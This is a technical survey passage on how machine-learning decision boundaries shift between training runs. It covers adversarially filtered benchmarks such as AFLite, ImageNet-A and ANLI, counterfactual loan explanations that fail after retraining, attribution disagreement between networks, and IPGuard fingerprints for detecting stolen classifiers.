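There is good evidence that AFLite removes real shortcuts. After filtering, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5% for a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, which should not be enough to solve the task. A separate experiment used a test designed to expose reliance on shared words. RoBERTa trained on a filtered third of SNLI scored 94.1% on one part of the test and 46.3% on another, compared with 88.4% and 28.2% for RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI.

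The remaining items are not necessarily close to a boundary. An item with a predictability score of 0.5 probably is, since only half of the linear classifiers label it correctly. An item with a score of zero also stays in the set, but every classifier gets it wrong, so it may lie deep inside the region for the wrong label.

ImageNet-A takes this further by deliberately excluding images near the boundary. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from public websites and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if either network labeled any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often each kind of confusion could appear and selected clear images by hand. For dragonflies, the number of photographs fell from 81,413 to 8,925 after the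 networks' filter, to 1,452 after the limit on confusions, and to 80 after the manual check. The whole set has 7,500 images.

If an image lies on the boundary of its correct class, that class must tie for the highest probability. If that probability can be at most 15%, the network must spread its probability over at least seven classes. Very few ImageNet-A images can meet this condition, so most lie well inside a wrong region.

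This may be why the ImageNet-A images transfer so well. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from the filtering networks and took no part in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary networks usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes, and the graduate students who built the set got about 90% of its images right. The adversarial examples that Katzir and Elovici placed just across one network's boundary fooled only a minority of new networks on average. The comparison is loose, because ImageNet-A uses real photographs and two filtering networks, but it fits the earlier finding that long steps across a boundary transfer more reliably than short ones. Images far on the wrong side of a boundary therefore seem better for a hard benchmark than images near it.

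For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), crowdworkers wrote sentence pairs for the same task as SNLI, saw immediately whether a model answered correctly, and earned rewards for pairs it got wrong. The target model was a large BERT model in the first of three rounds and a large RoBERTa model in the other two.

### Whether filtered sets are fair to all models

A filtered test set is a poor basis for comparing models if it is especially hard for the model that filtered it. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 pretrained language models and four datasets. They used each model in turn to filter the test items with a version of AFLite, then scored all 18 models on the remaining items. They fine-tuned the scored models separately on unfiltered data, so a filtering model and its scored counterpart shared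 only their pretrained starting point. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

Filtering with stronger models made the sets harder for almost all models. On MNLI, a dataset like SNLI but broader, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Filtering hurt the filtering model's own counterpart more than it hurt other models. Except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking, almost every model dropped several places when the same pretrained model had chosen the items, and none rose. The figures from Le Bras and colleagues may reflect the same effect. RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points on BERT-filtered items but by only 5.6 on RoBERTa-filtered ones, although the two sets also differ in size.

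Rankings shifted even among models unrelated to the filter, and some of this must be chance. If 18 models are spread evenly between 35% and 45%, neighbouring scores are about 0.6 points apart. With 1,000 items left, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points, so many places in the ranking would depend on which items happened to remain. Phang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. On the two multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

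Their results on ANLI are similar but rest on fewer models. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, the largest ones did better, and the large RoBERTa model that had served as the opponent scored well below chance.

The labels of filtered items can also be unreliable. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MNLI test item, and at least three had to agree. The stronger the filtering model, the less these people agreed about the items that survived. Items that people disagree about are close to the task's true boundary, but they are hard to score. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose one label and 40% another, a majority of five would choose the second label 32% of the time, making it the "correct" answer. A contrast set avoids this by using only clear items, with one on each side of the true boundary.

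Phang and colleagues note that low agreement among annotators need not mean that anyone made a mistake, since people can differ about what a sentence implies. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and having models predict the distribution of people's answers. Filtering with several different models might make the rankings more stable, but it would still select disproportionately many items with low agreement, because this happened with every filtering model they tried.

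The comparison between people and models is biased too, because a set chosen for a model's failures will lower the model's score more than people's, even if no shortcuts exist. On unfiltered SNLI, RoBERTa scored 4.5 points higher than people, and on the set filtered using RoBERTa, it scored 15.2 points lower. Le Bras and colleagues read this as a sign that the original benchmark overstated what models could do. The evidence on shortcuts makes that plausible, but the change in scores alone doesn't show it.

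Filtered sets also become easier as models improve. Le Bras and colleagues reported in 2020 that EfficientNet-B7, then one of the best image networks, got 20.6% of ImageNet-A right, ten times DenseNet-121's score. In their SNLI experiment, the set filtered with the oldest network was the easiest for RoBERTa. When a newer model scores better on such a set, part of the gain may come only from how much it differs from the filtering model.

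### Training data chosen with one model

Active learning raises the same problem for training data. Labels are expensive, so a model trained on a few examples selects the next ones for people to label, usually those for which its predictions are least certain. For a support vector machine, these are the examples closest to its decision boundary. People often use the labelled data to train another model after the one that selected them is no longer in use.

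Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested how well such data transfer between models. They used four text classification datasets and three types of model: a support vector machine, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence). Each model started with the same small random sample and then selected more texts in rounds. They then trained every type of model on each selection and compared the results with training on a random sample of the same size, averaging over ten repetitions.

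Texts selected by a model of the same type as the one being trained beat random samples in 60.9% of comparisons, while texts selected by a different type of model did so in 37.5%. In separating objective from subjective statements, for example, an LSTM trained on a fifth of the pool reached 86.7% with random texts and 87.6% with texts it had selected itself. It reached 86.3% with texts selected by the support vector machine and 85.8% with texts selected by the convolutional network.

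Most of these differences are no more than a point or two, so choosing data with the wrong model usually wastes effort but does little harm. Selected data also transferred well on another task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. A statistical tagger scored 73.8 when trained on random sentences, 75.5 on sentences it had selected itself and 75.4 on sentences selected by a neural network. Perhaps sentences with many unusual names are useful to any model, wherever its boundary lies.

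Lowell and colleagues compared different types of model, and their result is a reason to be cautious about reusing one model's boundary region across architectures. They did not compare repeated runs of the same recipe, so their result doesn't show how much two such runs would gain from each other's selections.

### How many failures a fresh run repeats

For repeated runs, calibration gives a definite answer. Suppose a designer trains one network, keeps every item it gets wrong, and then tests a second network trained with the same recipe. If $\varepsilon$ is an item's per-example error rate, the first run gets it wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and both runs do with probability $\varepsilon^2$. The share of the first run's failures that the second repeats is therefore

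$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]}.$$

As in the proof of Jordan's variance formula, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)]$ is half of $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]$ for two classes and calibrated runs. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon],$$

so the second run errs on only half of the items that the first got wrong. This is a derivation from Jordan's proof, not an experimental result, and it needs four assumptions:

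- There are two classes.
- The runs' votes are calibrated on the collection from which the items come.
- The second run is an independent run of the same recipe.
- The first run's failure is the only reason for choosing an item.

In the earlier example, 70% of runs answer "cat" on each of 100 images, and a run fails on 21 cats and 21 dogs. A second run repeats 30% of the cat failures and 70% of the dog failures, which makes $6.3 + 14.7 = 21$, or half of the 42. The second run repeats half of the failures however the runs split between "cat" and "dog".

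Suppose two networks each have a 5% error rate on a test set of 10,000 items, and the designer keeps only the 500 items that the first network gets wrong. The first network scores 0% on them by construction, and the second scores about 50%. The second network makes its other 250 or so errors on the 9,500 discarded items, so the whole gap comes from the selection.

With more than two classes, a fresh run repeats a larger share. If the votes are calibrated, Jordan's inequalities put it between one half and $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ classes. His CIFAR-10 networks allow a direct estimate that doesn't rely on calibration at all. With the averages given earlier for $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and for the error rate, the share repeated is

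$$1 - \frac{0.021}{0.0558} \approx 62\%.$$

Imperfect calibration also raises the share of one run's errors that another run repeats. Jiang and colleagues found that, for runs trained on the same data, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. In a two-class problem, a ratio of 1.3 would raise the share of repeated errors from 50% to about 62%.

ANLI appears to break the calibration assumption more severely. It has three classes, so a fresh run of a calibrated recipe should repeat at most two thirds of the failures, the same share as guessing. The RoBERTa model that Phang and colleagues tested scored well below chance. It was fine-tuned on different data from the opponent, so the comparison is not exact. But the crowdworkers were searching for a model's weaknesses, and any that came from pretraining would affect every model fine-tuned from the same weights.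 Deliberate searches probably find more shared errors than a filter that keeps whatever one run happens to get wrong.

Selecting only items that two runs both get wrong helps, but not by much for contested items. In the cat and dog example, two runs both get 21 of the 100 images wrong, and a third run gets 58% of those wrong. Requiring failures from many runs leaves items that nearly every run gets wrong. These are stable, but they will include any mislabeled items, because accurate networks' predictions will all differ from a wrong label.

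### How many runs an item needs

A designer can instead estimate each item's error rate from many runs and choose items by that rate. For $R$ independent runs, the estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{R}}.$$

Jordan's test image 776, which 36.2% of networks classified correctly, would need a surprisingly large number of runs:

| Runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
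|---|---|
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 60,000 | 0.2 |

With ten runs, the estimated share of networks that get the item right could easily be 20% or 50%. In about 11% of cases, most of the ten networks would be right even though most networks in general are wrong. Estimating the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 350 runs. That is feasible for a small image network, but for language models, even the PolyPythias collection has only ten seeds per size.

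When there are few runs, some easy items also get selected by chance. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 items have an error rate of 5%, and the designer keeps every item that at least three of ten runs get wrong. An easy item meets this criterion 1.15% of the time, so about 100 would end up in the set. New runs would then do better on the set than the first ten, even if the training recipe hadn't improved. The designer can avoid this mistake by using one batch of runs to choose the items and another to measure their error rates.

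The score on a whole set is much more stable than the result on any single item. On 500 items that each split the runs evenly, a single run's score has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points if its errors are independent. A designer who averaged ten runs per recipe could detect a difference of a few points between two recipes, even though nobody could predict how a new network will label any single item.

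Hard items often differ in kind from the training data, though, and the errors of Jordan's networks were not independent on such images. If errors on the 500 items had an average correlation of 0.02, the standard deviation of the total score would rise from 2.2 to 7.4 points. Anyone who builds a set of contested items should therefore measure how much its total score varies from run to run, rather than calculate that variation from the items' separate error rates.

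### Choosing between the designs

The best way to choose items depends on what should stay the same from one model to the next.

| Items chosen by | What stays the same in a new run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One run's failures | About half the failures, if there are two classes and the runs are calibrated | Unfair to the model that chose the items and to its relatives |
| Average behaviour over many runs | The share of runs that get each item right, as long as the recipe stays the same | Needs hundreds of runs for precise rates |
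| People, through labels and edits | The correct label and the edit that changes it | Needs expert time, and does not locate any model's boundary in advance |

Examples that one trained network gets wrong are easy to collect and useful for finding that network's weaknesses. They can also be benchmark candidates, as long as people check their labels and leave the network that failed on them out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues likewise advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model used to build it.

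Average behaviour across runs is the right basis for studying a training recipe, for instance to see whether a change in training makes a contested group of items more predictable. But it is unreliable for deciding which answers are correct, because a recipe can produce the wrong answer to the same item in nearly every run.

Items labeled by people are the safest choice for comparing different models, and of these, contrast sets are the most informative about boundaries. They would be more informative with repeated training runs. A consistency score of 60% could mean that every run solves the same 60% of the sets, or that each run solves a different 60%. In the first case, the training recipe consistently misplaces the boundary around the remaining sets, and changing the data might correct it. In the second, the recipe does not determine where the boundary falls around the sets, and averaging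 several networks might be enough. Ten runs would usually distinguish these two extremes but would be too few to estimate precisely how often any one set is solved.

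## Boundary points as explanations of single decisions

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have altered a model's decision. This differs from a contrast set, for which experts edited an input until its correct label changed. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that the model would have approved it if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. The altered application is the counterfactual, and it lies on the model's decision boundary or just past it.

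Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for approval, and suppose the bank approves when it is at least 0.5. The counterfactual for a refused application $x$ is then

$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \|z - x\| \quad \text{such that } m(z) \geq 0.5.$$

Which boundary point is nearest to an input depends on how one measures the size of a change. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to alter few features, while minimizing straight-line distance usually spreads the change over many.

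Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that finding a counterfactual is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example. Applicants need a counterfactual that also works on the next network. The similarity is a bad sign for them, because the adversarial examples that Katzir and Elovici placed just across one network's boundary fooled only a minority of new networks.

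### An applicant who follows the advice

Suppose the bank's model looks only at income and existing debt, in thousands of dollars, and approves when

$$\text{income} - 0.5 \times \text{debt} \geq 40.$$

An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20 scores 35, so the model refuses. The smallest total change that helps is to raise the income to 50. While the applicant works towards that, the bank retrains its model, which now approves when

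$$\text{income} - 0.6 \times \text{debt} \geq 39.$$

The applicant returns with an income of 50 and the same debt, scores 38, and gets a second refusal.

At a debt of 10, both models require an income of 45, and for debts between 5 and 15 their requirements differ by at most $500. If most applicants have debts in that range, the models will agree on almost everyone and have almost equal accuracy. This applicant was unlucky to have an unusual debt and to receive advice that met the old requirement exactly.

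| Advice | Total change | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income to 50 | 5 | Approves | Refuses |
| Raise income to 51 | 6 | Approves | Approves |
| Reduce debt to 10 | 10 | Approves | Approves |

The second and third rows correspond to two common remedies. Both require a larger change from the applicant, either to move further past the boundary or to reach a region where the data are dense enough to keep the boundary from shifting.

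### How often the advice fails

Black and colleagues measured this for networks with one to three hidden layers on six datasets. Three are about credit (German Credit, Taiwanese Credit and HELOC, which covers home-equity loans). The other three cover brain recordings of seizures, fetal heart recordings (CTG) and doses of the drug warfarin. For each dataset, they trained one network and computed counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 networks with new initial weights, and 100 more with the original initial weights but one training example removed. The invalidation rate is the share of these networks that label the counterfactual differently than the first network does.

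The table gives invalidation rates in percent for a search that minimizes straight-line distance. The last two columns show the effect of a remedy, Stable Neighbor Search.

| Dataset | New initial weights | One example removed | New initial weights, with remedy | Average change, without and with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56 | 36 | 6 | 4.49, 6.23 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 72 | 27 | 4 | 2.65, 4.68 |
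| HELOC | 61 | 55 | 0 | 0.11, 1.71 |
| Seizure | 77 | 64 | 13 | 8.23, 9.60 |
| CTG | 49 | 48 | 0 | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Warfarin | 30 | 35 | 0 | 0.54, 0.90 |

Removing one person from the training data invalidated between 27% and 64% of the counterfactuals. Black and colleagues switched off hardware noise in these runs, so the result fits the evidence that training can amplify a tiny disturbance at the start.

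The changes in the table are not always the smallest possible. A different search reached the boundary of the German Credit network with an average change of 1.02 instead of 4.49, and its counterfactuals failed slightly more often, at 61%. Neither search succeeded for every input, so the two averages are based on somewhat different groups of people.

An invalidation rate is a pairwise disagreement rate measured on points that a search has placed close to one network's boundary, which is why it is so much higher than the rates on ordinary test data. If only income could change and each training run set its own minimum income for this applicant, advice to earn exactly the current minimum would fail half the time, because an independently trained replacement is as likely to set a higher minimum as a lower one.

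A search over many features should do worse than this because, like searches for adversarial examples, it finds places where the current network's boundary is unusually close. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested counterfactuals on 50 networks with new initial weights, and their results mostly fit this expectation. Counterfactuals that minimized straight-line distance failed in 86.5% of cases on HELOC, 73.4% on German Credit and 80.3% on CTG. Those that minimized the sum of absolute changes, which probably altered fewer features, failed in 61.2%, 41.2% and 25.4%. The rates below 50% may be due to searches that went some way past the boundary.

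### Moving further and finding stable places

Black and colleagues found that the size of a change poorly predicts whether it will remain valid after retraining, so asking for a larger change is not a reliable remedy. In a linear regression on each dataset, size explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in invalidation rates. One reason is that a deep network's boundary can have many pieces, so moving away from one piece may bring the applicant closer to another. Another is that the total change includes both the distance from the applicant to the boundary and the distance from the boundary to the counterfactual, and only the second protects against a shift in the boundary. An applicant who starts far from the boundary needs a large change just to reach it.

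Stable Neighbor Search therefore looks for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. It begins with an ordinary counterfactual and searches a ball around it for the point $x'$ that maximizes

$$\int_0^1 m(t x')\,dt,$$

the average approval probability on the straight line from the all-zero input to $x'$. Black and colleagues first wanted to penalize the steepest slope on this line, but optimizing that requires expensive second derivatives. They replaced it with the area under the curve, which is large when the probability rises early and then stays high.

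This makes the result depend on how the data are coded. If the features are standardized, the zero input represents an average person, but if they are scaled from 0 to 1, it represents a person with the lowest value of every feature. The supporting theorem covers retraining of the last layer only, and bounds the change in the network's average gradient rather than the risk of a new refusal, as Black and colleagues acknowledge. The bound stays above zero even when the weights don't change. The experimental results are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

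Hamman and colleagues instead sample points around a candidate. They draw $k$ neighbours $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each feature and compute

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(m(x_i) - \gamma\|x-x_i\|\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope that any of the models can have. If $M$ is a retrained model and $\gamma_m$ is the steepest slope of the original, they prove that

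$$P\big(M(x) \geq R(x) - \epsilon\big) \geq 1 - \exp\left(\frac{-k\epsilon^2}{8(\gamma_m+\gamma)^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

So if $R(x) - \epsilon$ is at least 0.5, the retrained model will very probably approve.

The proof has two steps. First, a retrained model's output at $x$ can be lower than its output at a neighbour by at most $\gamma$ times the distance between the two points. Second, the retrained model's average output over many neighbours should be close to the original model's.

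That second step carries nearly all the risk of retraining, and the theorem mostly assumes it. Hamman and colleagues assume that the retrained models' average output at any point equals the original model's output there. They also require each retrained model's average over the neighbourhood to be within $\epsilon/2$ of the original's. With 1,000 neighbours, $\sigma = 0.1$, both slopes equal to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a chance of failure below one in a trillion. This cannot be the chance that a new seed leads to a refusal, because it shrinks as one samples more neighbours, which does not make retraining safer.

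Their own results make the first assumption doubtful for counterfactuals. If the retrained HELOC networks gave a boundary point an average probability of 0.5 but only 13.5% of them approved it, the networks that refused would need to average at least 0.42, even if those that approved were certain. The refusing networks would therefore have to be nearly undecided. More likely, the search found points where the original network's output was higher than a typical retrained network's. The assumption would be more reasonable if the bank used the average of a large ensemble.

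The theorem is also hard to apply because $\gamma$ is usually unknown. With 23 features, as in HELOC, the neighbours lie about 0.47 from the candidate on average, so $R(x)$ can exceed 0.5 only if $\gamma$ is below about 1.06. The experiments therefore use a relaxed measure that replaces $\gamma\|x-x_i\|$ with $|m(x)-m(x_i)|$ and has no guarantee. If the model gives the candidate and half of its neighbours a probability of 0.9, and the other half 0.7, the relaxed score is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. T-Rex:I moves an ordinary counterfactual in the direction that increases this score until the score passes a chosen threshold.

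For each dataset, the next table gives the average change, measured as straight-line distance, and then the percentage of cases that networks with new initial weights still approved. ROAR, an earlier method, looks for a change that still works under the worst small alteration of the model's weights.

| Method | HELOC | German Credit | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 0.11, 13.5% | 0.48, 26.6% | 0.08, 19.7% |
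| T-Rex:I | 0.29, 98.5% | 1.20, 99.2% | 0.42, 100% |
| Stable Neighbor Search | 0.31, 97.9% | 1.44, 99.9% | 1.07, 100% |
| ROAR | 1.91, 86.3% | 6.81, 87.8% | 1.35, 98.9% |
| Nearest approved training example | 0.56, 51.1% | 2.50, 95.3% | 0.15, 70.5% |
| Nearest training example that passes the stability test | 0.77, 84.0% | 3.04, 100% | 1.00, 100% |

T-Rex:I required changes between 2.5 and about 5 times as large as the smallest change. This is a substantial increase, but the smallest change fails four times in five. ROAR's poor results on the two credit datasets are understandable, because two training runs can have very different weights and still behave alike, so a limit on weight changes is a poor model of retraining.

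A survival rate of 98.5% is an average over people and networks. It could mean that every applicant has a 1.5% risk of a second refusal, or that a few applicants would be refused again with almost every new network. The second case would be worse, but a lender could detect it by testing each person's advice on many networks before giving it.

### Staying close to real people

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) compare the smallest input changes that flip a decision with ones that keep the input realistic in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. To find the realistic changes, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each person's data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. They search over these numbers so that the result resembles the people in the data.

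One of their examples is a person who had paid three bills 30 to 59 days late, none 60 to 89 days late, and four more than 90 days late. A method that minimizes the change produced a counterfactual with one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more 60 to 89 days late, which amounts to advice to pay later. Another method's counterfactual had the person owning −0.13 real-estate loans. The realistic counterfactual had no late payments.

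Pawelczyk and colleagues tested linear models and random forests on two credit datasets. In almost every comparison, realistic counterfactuals still worked after a switch to another model with a similar error rate more often than the smallest changes did, though they required larger changes. They were probably more stable for the same reason as in the loan example, where both models made the same decisions about people with ordinary debts.

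Realism isn't sufficient, though, because real people can also be close to the boundary. In Hamman and colleagues' experiments with neural networks on HELOC, the nearest approved training example was a real case, but new networks approved it only 51.1% of the time.

Pawelczyk and colleagues state that, given a perfect model of the data, the realistic change is less than twice as large as the smallest change. This can't be true of every classifier. In the earlier linear example, all data lie on the first axis and the boundary is $x_1 + w_2x_2 = 0$. If $w_2 = 2$, the point (−1, 0) is 0.45 from the boundary, but the nearest boundary point on the axis is 1 away, more than twice as far. In Hamman and colleagues' results on the two credit datasets, reaching the nearest approved training example took a change about five times as large as the smallest change.

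Stability and realism can also conflict. On CTG, an outlier test flagged every counterfactual from Stable Neighbor Search. It also flagged about two thirds of the stable training examples, even though these were real recordings. Perhaps the networks are most confident about extreme cases.

### Requiring several models to agree

A more direct remedy is to look for the smallest change that several models would all accept. For two models $f$ and $g$ that approve when their score is positive, Pawelczyk and colleagues define it as

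$$c^*(f,g) = \arg\min_c \|c\| \quad \text{such that } f(x+c) > 0 \text{ and } g(x+c) > 0.$$

They prove an upper limit on its average size. The limit rises with the average difference between the two models' scores among people whom at least one model rejects. It does not depend directly on overall accuracy, so two models can be equally accurate on the whole population and still make advice hard to follow for the people who need it.

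In the loan example, satisfying both models requires an income of 51 instead of 50. A short calculation shows how many models one would need. Suppose again that only income can change, and the bank advises the smallest income that satisfies $K$ independent runs of its recipe. A new run refuses only if its minimum is higher than all the others. Each of the $K+1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest minimum, so the chance of refusal is

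$$\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

This is the 50% baseline with one run, 10% with nine, and 1% with 99. If the minimum incomes have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1,000, an applicant needs about $1,500 more than the average minimum to satisfy nine runs and about $2,500 more to satisfy 99. The required income rises slowly, but the bank has to train many networks. A search over many features would need even more networks, because it could again exploit places where all the sampled boundaries happen to be close.

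This calculation holds only while the training recipe stays the same. If the bank changes its data or architecture, the new model isn't another draw from the same distribution. More recent work on counterfactuals for groups of models includes *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025).

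No method can guarantee that a counterfactual will stay valid under every new model. Hamman and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any counterfactual, a model that reverses the original model's decision at that point and leaves its other decisions unchanged. Ordinary retraining is unlikely to produce such a model, but a lender who wanted to avoid approving certain people could build one.

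### Explanations that use the boundary's direction

An attribution explains a decision by assigning each feature a number for its contribution. The simplest attribution is the gradient of the network's score with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. At a boundary point where the score is smooth, this direction is perpendicular to the boundary.

Away from the boundary, the gradient is less closely connected to it. Black and colleagues consider networks made of units that output zero for negative inputs, which divide the input space into regions and are linear in each. If the boundary crosses a region, the gradient anywhere in that region is perpendicular to that piece of the boundary. If it doesn't, the gradient is perpendicular only to an imaginary extension of a boundary piece. A boundary-based attribution avoids this by taking the gradient at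 a nearby boundary point.

The direction toward the boundary can stay nearly the same across models even when the boundary point changes. In the loan example, the gradients of the two models are (1, −0.5) and (1, −0.6), about 4 degrees apart. Both correctly indicate that income helps and debt hurts, even though the specific advice failed.

It can also happen the other way round. Consider a classifier with one input and the score

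$$x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The rippled score can give a different label from the plain score $x$ only when $x$ is within 0.01 of zero, but its gradient ranges from −9 to 11, while the gradient of $x$ is always 1. Agreement on labels therefore places no useful limit on how much gradients can differ. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a line from a baseline input to the actual one, would remove most of this ripple.

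Averaging over inputs doesn't help when the boundaries tilt differently. Classifiers B and C from the earlier example agree on more than 99% of the data, but B's two most important features are the first and second, while C's are the first and third. Each classifier's gradient is the same at every input, so averaging it along a line changes nothing.

Apicella and colleagues compared attributions in the pools of networks they used to study ambiguity. They looked only at pairs of networks that gave an input the same label. For each pair, they took the $k$ features with the highest attributions in each network and calculated

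$$\frac{\text{number of features in both lists}}{k},$$

with $k$ set to 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of all features. They repeated this with four methods: gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion (which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score back through the network).

Networks that gave an input the same label often emphasized different features. On the tabular datasets, all four methods generally showed the least overlap in these features when the initial weights varied or when all sources of randomness varied together, and more overlap when only the data order or the dropout varied. On the image datasets, the source of randomness mattered less. Excluding the less accurate networks there hardly affected the overlap, so picking models with nearly the best accuracy would not have made their explanations agree.

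Two random lists that each contain 10% of the features share 10% of their entries on average, however many features there are. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance overlap may be more likely for CIFAR-10, because the top 10% includes about 307 values there and only a handful on tabular data, but a larger number only makes the chance overlap less variable. With two features per list, as on their smallest dataset, one accidental match produces an overlap of 50%. A fair comparison between datasets would require subtracting the expected 10%.

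They recommend combining the attributions of several networks and reporting how much these vary, for instance by giving the share of networks in which each feature ranks among the most important. Averaging would cancel the random tilts in the earlier example, but it can also hide the second feature, which affects classifier B's decisions. The averaged explanation would then be wrong for someone who was refused a loan by B.

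### Explaining a model or explaining the task

Whether disagreement between runs is a problem depends on what the explanation is about. To explain why a particular deployed model refused an application, that model's own boundary is the right one to examine. In the loan example, the first model would have approved the application at an income of 50, whatever later models would decide. Submitting the altered application to the same model tests this explanation. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on something it shouldn't also needs its actual boundary, including any quirks that other seeds would not reproduce.

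Advice concerns whichever model will be in use when the applicant returns. Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from advising the applicant for this reason, and note that the usual methods assume the current model will never change. A lender can give advice that survives retraining, or promise to judge returning applicants by the old model for a fixed period. The promise would require nothing extra of the applicant, but the lender would have to maintain the old model and accept its mistakes.

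An explanation of a training recipe should report how often a pattern occurs across runs, because one network's gradient is only a single sample. An example is "debt lowers the score in 97 of 100 runs."

Claims about the task itself need evidence from outside the models. Banerjee and colleagues caution that models can agree on a prediction and all be wrong, and the same applies to explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a person could get credit by going from five credit cards to three. Every model might learn that people with fewer cards repay more often, but that wouldn't show that closing two cards makes anyone more likely to repay. Testing whether it does would require data on people who closed cards.

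## Boundary points used to tell models apart

Some methods use inputs on which separately trained models disagree. The answers to these inputs can identify one particular model, or show which of several models responds most like a person. These methods depend on the boundary moving when a model is retrained, whereas a lender who gives advice or a designer who picks benchmark items wants it to stay in place. Recognising copies also requires a boundary that changes little when a single model is slightly altered, since a thief may well alter a stolen network before using it.

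### Fingerprints for stolen classifiers

Suppose a company suspects a competitor of running a stolen copy of its classifier. It can send inputs to the competitor's service and read the labels, but it can't inspect the model. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, proposed comparing the two models' labels near the boundary. The owner finds 100 points close to its own classifier's boundary and records their labels. These points and labels form a fingerprint. The matching rate is the share of the points that the suspect model labels the same way. If it exceeds a threshold, the owner treats the suspect as a likely copy and looks for further evidence.

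Extracting a fingerprint from a finished model leaves its accuracy unchanged. Watermarking, the older alternative, involves training the model to give prearranged answers to certain inputs, which can reduce its accuracy.

Each search starts from a training image with label $i$ and aims for the class $j$ that the classifier considers least likely for that image. If $Z_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$, the method changes the image step by step to minimize

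$$\max\big(0,\,Z_i(x)-Z_j(x)+k\big)+\max\big(0,\,\max_{t\neq i,j}Z_t(x)-Z_i(x)\big).$$

This reaches zero when the score for $j$ is at least $k$ above the score for $i$ and no third class scores higher than $i$. The finished point lies just inside the region for $j$ as measured by score margin, with $i$ as the runner-up. The method doesn't control the point's distance to the boundary.

The value of $k$ matters because even a tiny change to the model could flip the label of a point exactly on the boundary, while other models are more likely to agree on a point far inside a region. Cao and colleagues found both problems on CIFAR-10 when they tried two simpler searches. When they took one large step along the gradient's signs, altered copies matched on 74% to 92% of points, but independent networks of the same architecture matched on as many as 66%. When they took small steps and stopped as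 soon as the label changed, the independent networks matched on at most 1%, but one pruned copy matched on only 9%.

With a well-chosen $k$, IPGuard avoids both problems. The table gives its matching rates.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with further training | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Copy with some weights removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy with some filters removed | 71–100% | 99–100% | 90–99% |
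| Same architecture and data, new initial weights | 0–9% | 0–2% | not tested |
| Neural network of another architecture | 0–3% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The fourth row matters most for repeated runs. For each of the two CIFAR datasets, Cao and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same architecture and training data as the owner's network but with new initial weights. Their accuracy was almost the same as the owner's. On ImageNet they used ten ready-made networks of other designs, so that result doesn't show the effect of changing only the seed.

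Some of the copies had changed considerably. In one, Cao and colleagues reset the last layer to random weights and retrained the whole network, yet the copy still matched on every CIFAR point. This fits the earlier evidence that a disturbance at the start of training matters far more than one of similar size later.

### What a failed match means

A matching rate of zero does not show that a new network's boundary is far from the owner's. A point matches only if the new network gives it the label $j$, which was the least likely class for the original image according to the owner's network. The match fails if the new network's boundary lies slightly further along the same path, because the point still gets the label $i$, or if the point falls into a third class. The test therefore supports a narrower claim than Cao and colleagues' conclusion that networks with different initial weights have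 substantially different boundaries.

If the search did not select for peculiarities of one network, about half of all new runs or more would match. The observed rates are 9% or less, so the search strongly favors places where the owner's boundary is unusually close to the image, as searches for adversarial examples and counterfactuals do. This bias makes a fingerprint distinctive, but advice based on counterfactuals is less likely to survive retraining because of it.

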